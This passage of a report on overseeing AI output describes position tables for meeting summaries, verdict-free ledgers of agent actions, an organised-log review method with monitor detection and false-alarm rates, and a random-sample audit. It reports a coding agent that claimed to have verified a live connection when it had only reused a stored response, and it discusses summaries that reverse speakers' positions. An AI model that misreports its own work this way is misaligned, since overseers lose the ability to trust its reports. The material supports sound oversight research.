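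A further column records changes of mind by giving the status of each position. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) describes a store of company knowledge that marks every claim as proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded. A superseded claim drops out of ordinary searches, but people can still reach it from the claim that replaced it. *Speak for Me* (2026) uses a comparable record for meetings, which lists each point with its speaker and the number of the utterance it came from.

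For the invented meeting, a correct table would look like this:

| Line | Whose position | Position | Condition or doubt | Exact words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bell | for 1 March | none | "I support releasing on 1 March." | withdrawn in line 7 |
| 3 | Chen | won't approve the release | unless the outside auditors sign off first | "I won't approve the release unless the outside auditors sign off first." | current |
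| 4 | Haddad, relayed by Dahl | logging is inadequate | Dahl has not looked | "she thinks the logging is inadequate" | current, second-hand |
| 5 | Evans | failure rate around 2 per cent | "might"; short tests only | "The failure rate might be around 2 per cent" | current |
| 6 | Dahl | won't call a limited trial unreasonable | none | "I wouldn't call a limited trial unreasonable." | current |
| 7 | Bell | no longer supports 1 March | none | "I withdraw my support for 1 March." | current |
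| 8 | Ortiz, as chair | no decision today | meet again after the audit | "we decide nothing today" | current |

Comparing the faulty summary with this table quickly exposes three of its errors. The status column shows that Bell no longer supports the date. The second column shows that the opinion about the logging is Haddad's. The fourth shows that the failure rate is an estimate from short tests. The last row also shows that no decision was made, which the summary omits.

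The table might not catch the other two errors. If it is filled in carelessly, the model might enter Chen's position as "approve" and the condition as "auditors sign off", which fits both the summary's false promise and Chen's actual words. It might also enter Dahl's position as "unreasonable". Someone would then have to read the exact words to find either error. The table also won't help if the transcript names the wrong speaker or if Dahl misreported Haddad. And if the model overlooks line 7, the table will list Bell as a supporter, with a genuine quotation as evidence.

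Nobody seems to have measured how well this table works, but Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*. They had GPT-4o extract separate facts from a transcript, check them, rank them, plan an outline and then write the summary. On a scale where 5 is the worst, the median score for invented content fell from 3 to 1 on 50 recorded meetings and from 4 to 1 on 50 simulated ones. Scores for omissions fell by two and three points respectively. An LLM judge developed by the same research group assigned the scores, which don't measure how often the summaries reversed someone's position.

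Keeping the steps separate seems to matter. When Kirstein and colleagues had the model extract facts and rate their relevance in one step, the score for invented content rose to 5. Every version with merged steps scored 4 for omissions, compared with 1 for the full procedure.

An overseer who adopts their method should change one part of the extraction prompt, which tells the model to filter out hedged statements, such as those that begin "Maybe we should…". Filtering these out makes the minutes tidy, but it could delete Evans's estimate or a polite colleague's only objection. For a table meant for oversight, the prompt should tell the model to keep hedged statements.

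### Ledgers of what an agent did

A ledger serves roughly the same purpose for an agent's log as the table does for a meeting. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this kind of record, which is written once and checked later against new rules. The writer is instructed not to include any verdict, so the model that reads the ledger cannot simply copy an earlier judgement.

The researchers tested this on 900 runs. They measured accuracy as the probability that the reader rates a run that broke the rule as more suspicious than one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. Among rules that combined several facts, the ledger's advantage was largest for one that depended on the user's own words, which barred the agent from emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. On that rule, the same small model scored 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full log. A larger model with the full log scored 0.63.

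Ledgers also save money when an organisation has more than one rule to check. On the longest set of office tasks, checking eight rules separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run with a ledger and 240,000 with the full log. For a single rule, the ledger cost slightly more because writing it adds an expense.

The main danger is that a fact missing from the ledger, such as the wording of a refusal, is missing from every later check. In computer-use tasks, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and accuracy was 0.77 with the ledger and 0.90 with the full log. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. They advise organisations to keep the original logs and have a person read them before any serious decision.

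### Reviewing long runs with the evidence attached

A ledger still depends on a model's wording. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes a method that avoids this by sorting the log without rewriting it. An ordinary program groups each user request with the actions and replies that followed, keeps the original order, and links related tasks. A language model acting as a monitor then reads the result and points out decisions the user should check, citing the log entries behind them.

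Because no model rewords the entries, this step cannot turn "don't" into "do". But the organised view leaves out user messages that the program cannot connect to any action or reply, which could include an instruction that an agent ignored.

The researchers also built a three-part test called AgentMonBench. The first part removes 484 requirements from 100 task descriptions, and the monitor has to identify behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers. The second makes 500 changes to the behaviour of 100 programs, all of which still pass their existing tests afterwards. The third, which is closest to ordinary oversight, uses 100 real coding sessions cut off just before the user objected to something, and the monitor has to identify the decision that the user should check.

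On the real sessions, the organised view modestly helped all eight models find the evidence. The share of cases in which a monitor cited at least one correct entry rose by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model, and the average rose from about 51% to 56%.

A separate test mixed 50 sessions that contained such a decision with 50 that did not:

| Monitor | Caught, full log | Caught, organised view | False alarms, full log | False alarms, organised view |
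|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all of the decisions because it flagged almost everything. The organised view helped GLM-5.3 most, cutting its false alarms by more than half, but the model still missed almost half of the decisions.

Better organisation alone won't close that gap. In every real session where these three monitors had failed, the researchers found that the relevant entries were in view and the monitors had misjudged them. A person reading the same entries might do better, but the study did not test that.

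The method did well in five demonstrations with the coding agent Codex. In one, the agent reported that it had verified a connection to an outside service, although the check had only reused a stored response. With the review on, Codex found this and stated that the live connection was unverified. The researchers ran each case only once with the review and once without, so the demonstrations illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

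### An audit by random sample

None of these measurements tells an organisation how often its own summaries reverse a position. To find out, it can check a random sample:

1. List all the summaries from a given period and draw 100 at random, including those that look fine.
2. Have a checker read each source in full, before seeing the summary, and write down everyone's final position with its conditions.
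3. Compare these notes with every position the summary states. Count reversals, partial shifts and wrong names separately.
4. Note any decisive position that the summary omits.
5. Report each rate together with its uncertainty.

The order in the second step matters because a checker who reads the summary first may stay close to it, as officials may have done with the themes that consultation tools ticked. An LLM judge can suggest extra summaries to read, but these should be kept out of the random sample because they would distort the rate.

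Suppose the checkers find no reversals in 100 summaries. The true rate could still be above zero. If a proportion p of all summaries contain a reversal, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

So at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3%. In an organisation that produces 10,000 summaries a year, that would be up to 300 with a reversed position. A handy shortcut for a clean sample is to divide 3 by its size:

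| Summaries checked, no reversals found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

If the checkers find reversals in three of 100 summaries, the best estimate is 3%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The sample size is the number of summaries, even if each one states five positions. Errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, so checking 500 positions across 100 summaries gives the organisation less information than 500 independent checks would.

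The calculation also assumes that checkers notice every reversal. If they miss half, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. An organisation can estimate how many its checkers miss by adding a few summaries with known errors without telling them, or by having a second person repeat some of the checks.

Checking 100 summaries at half an hour each takes 50 hours, which is a lot for one committee but little for a department that summarises thousands of meetings. A small body could use the time better by checking every summary in which one person's consent decides the matter, as Chen's does. Larger organisations should sample those summaries separately, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one among the summaries that matter most. They also need to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model or the instructions.
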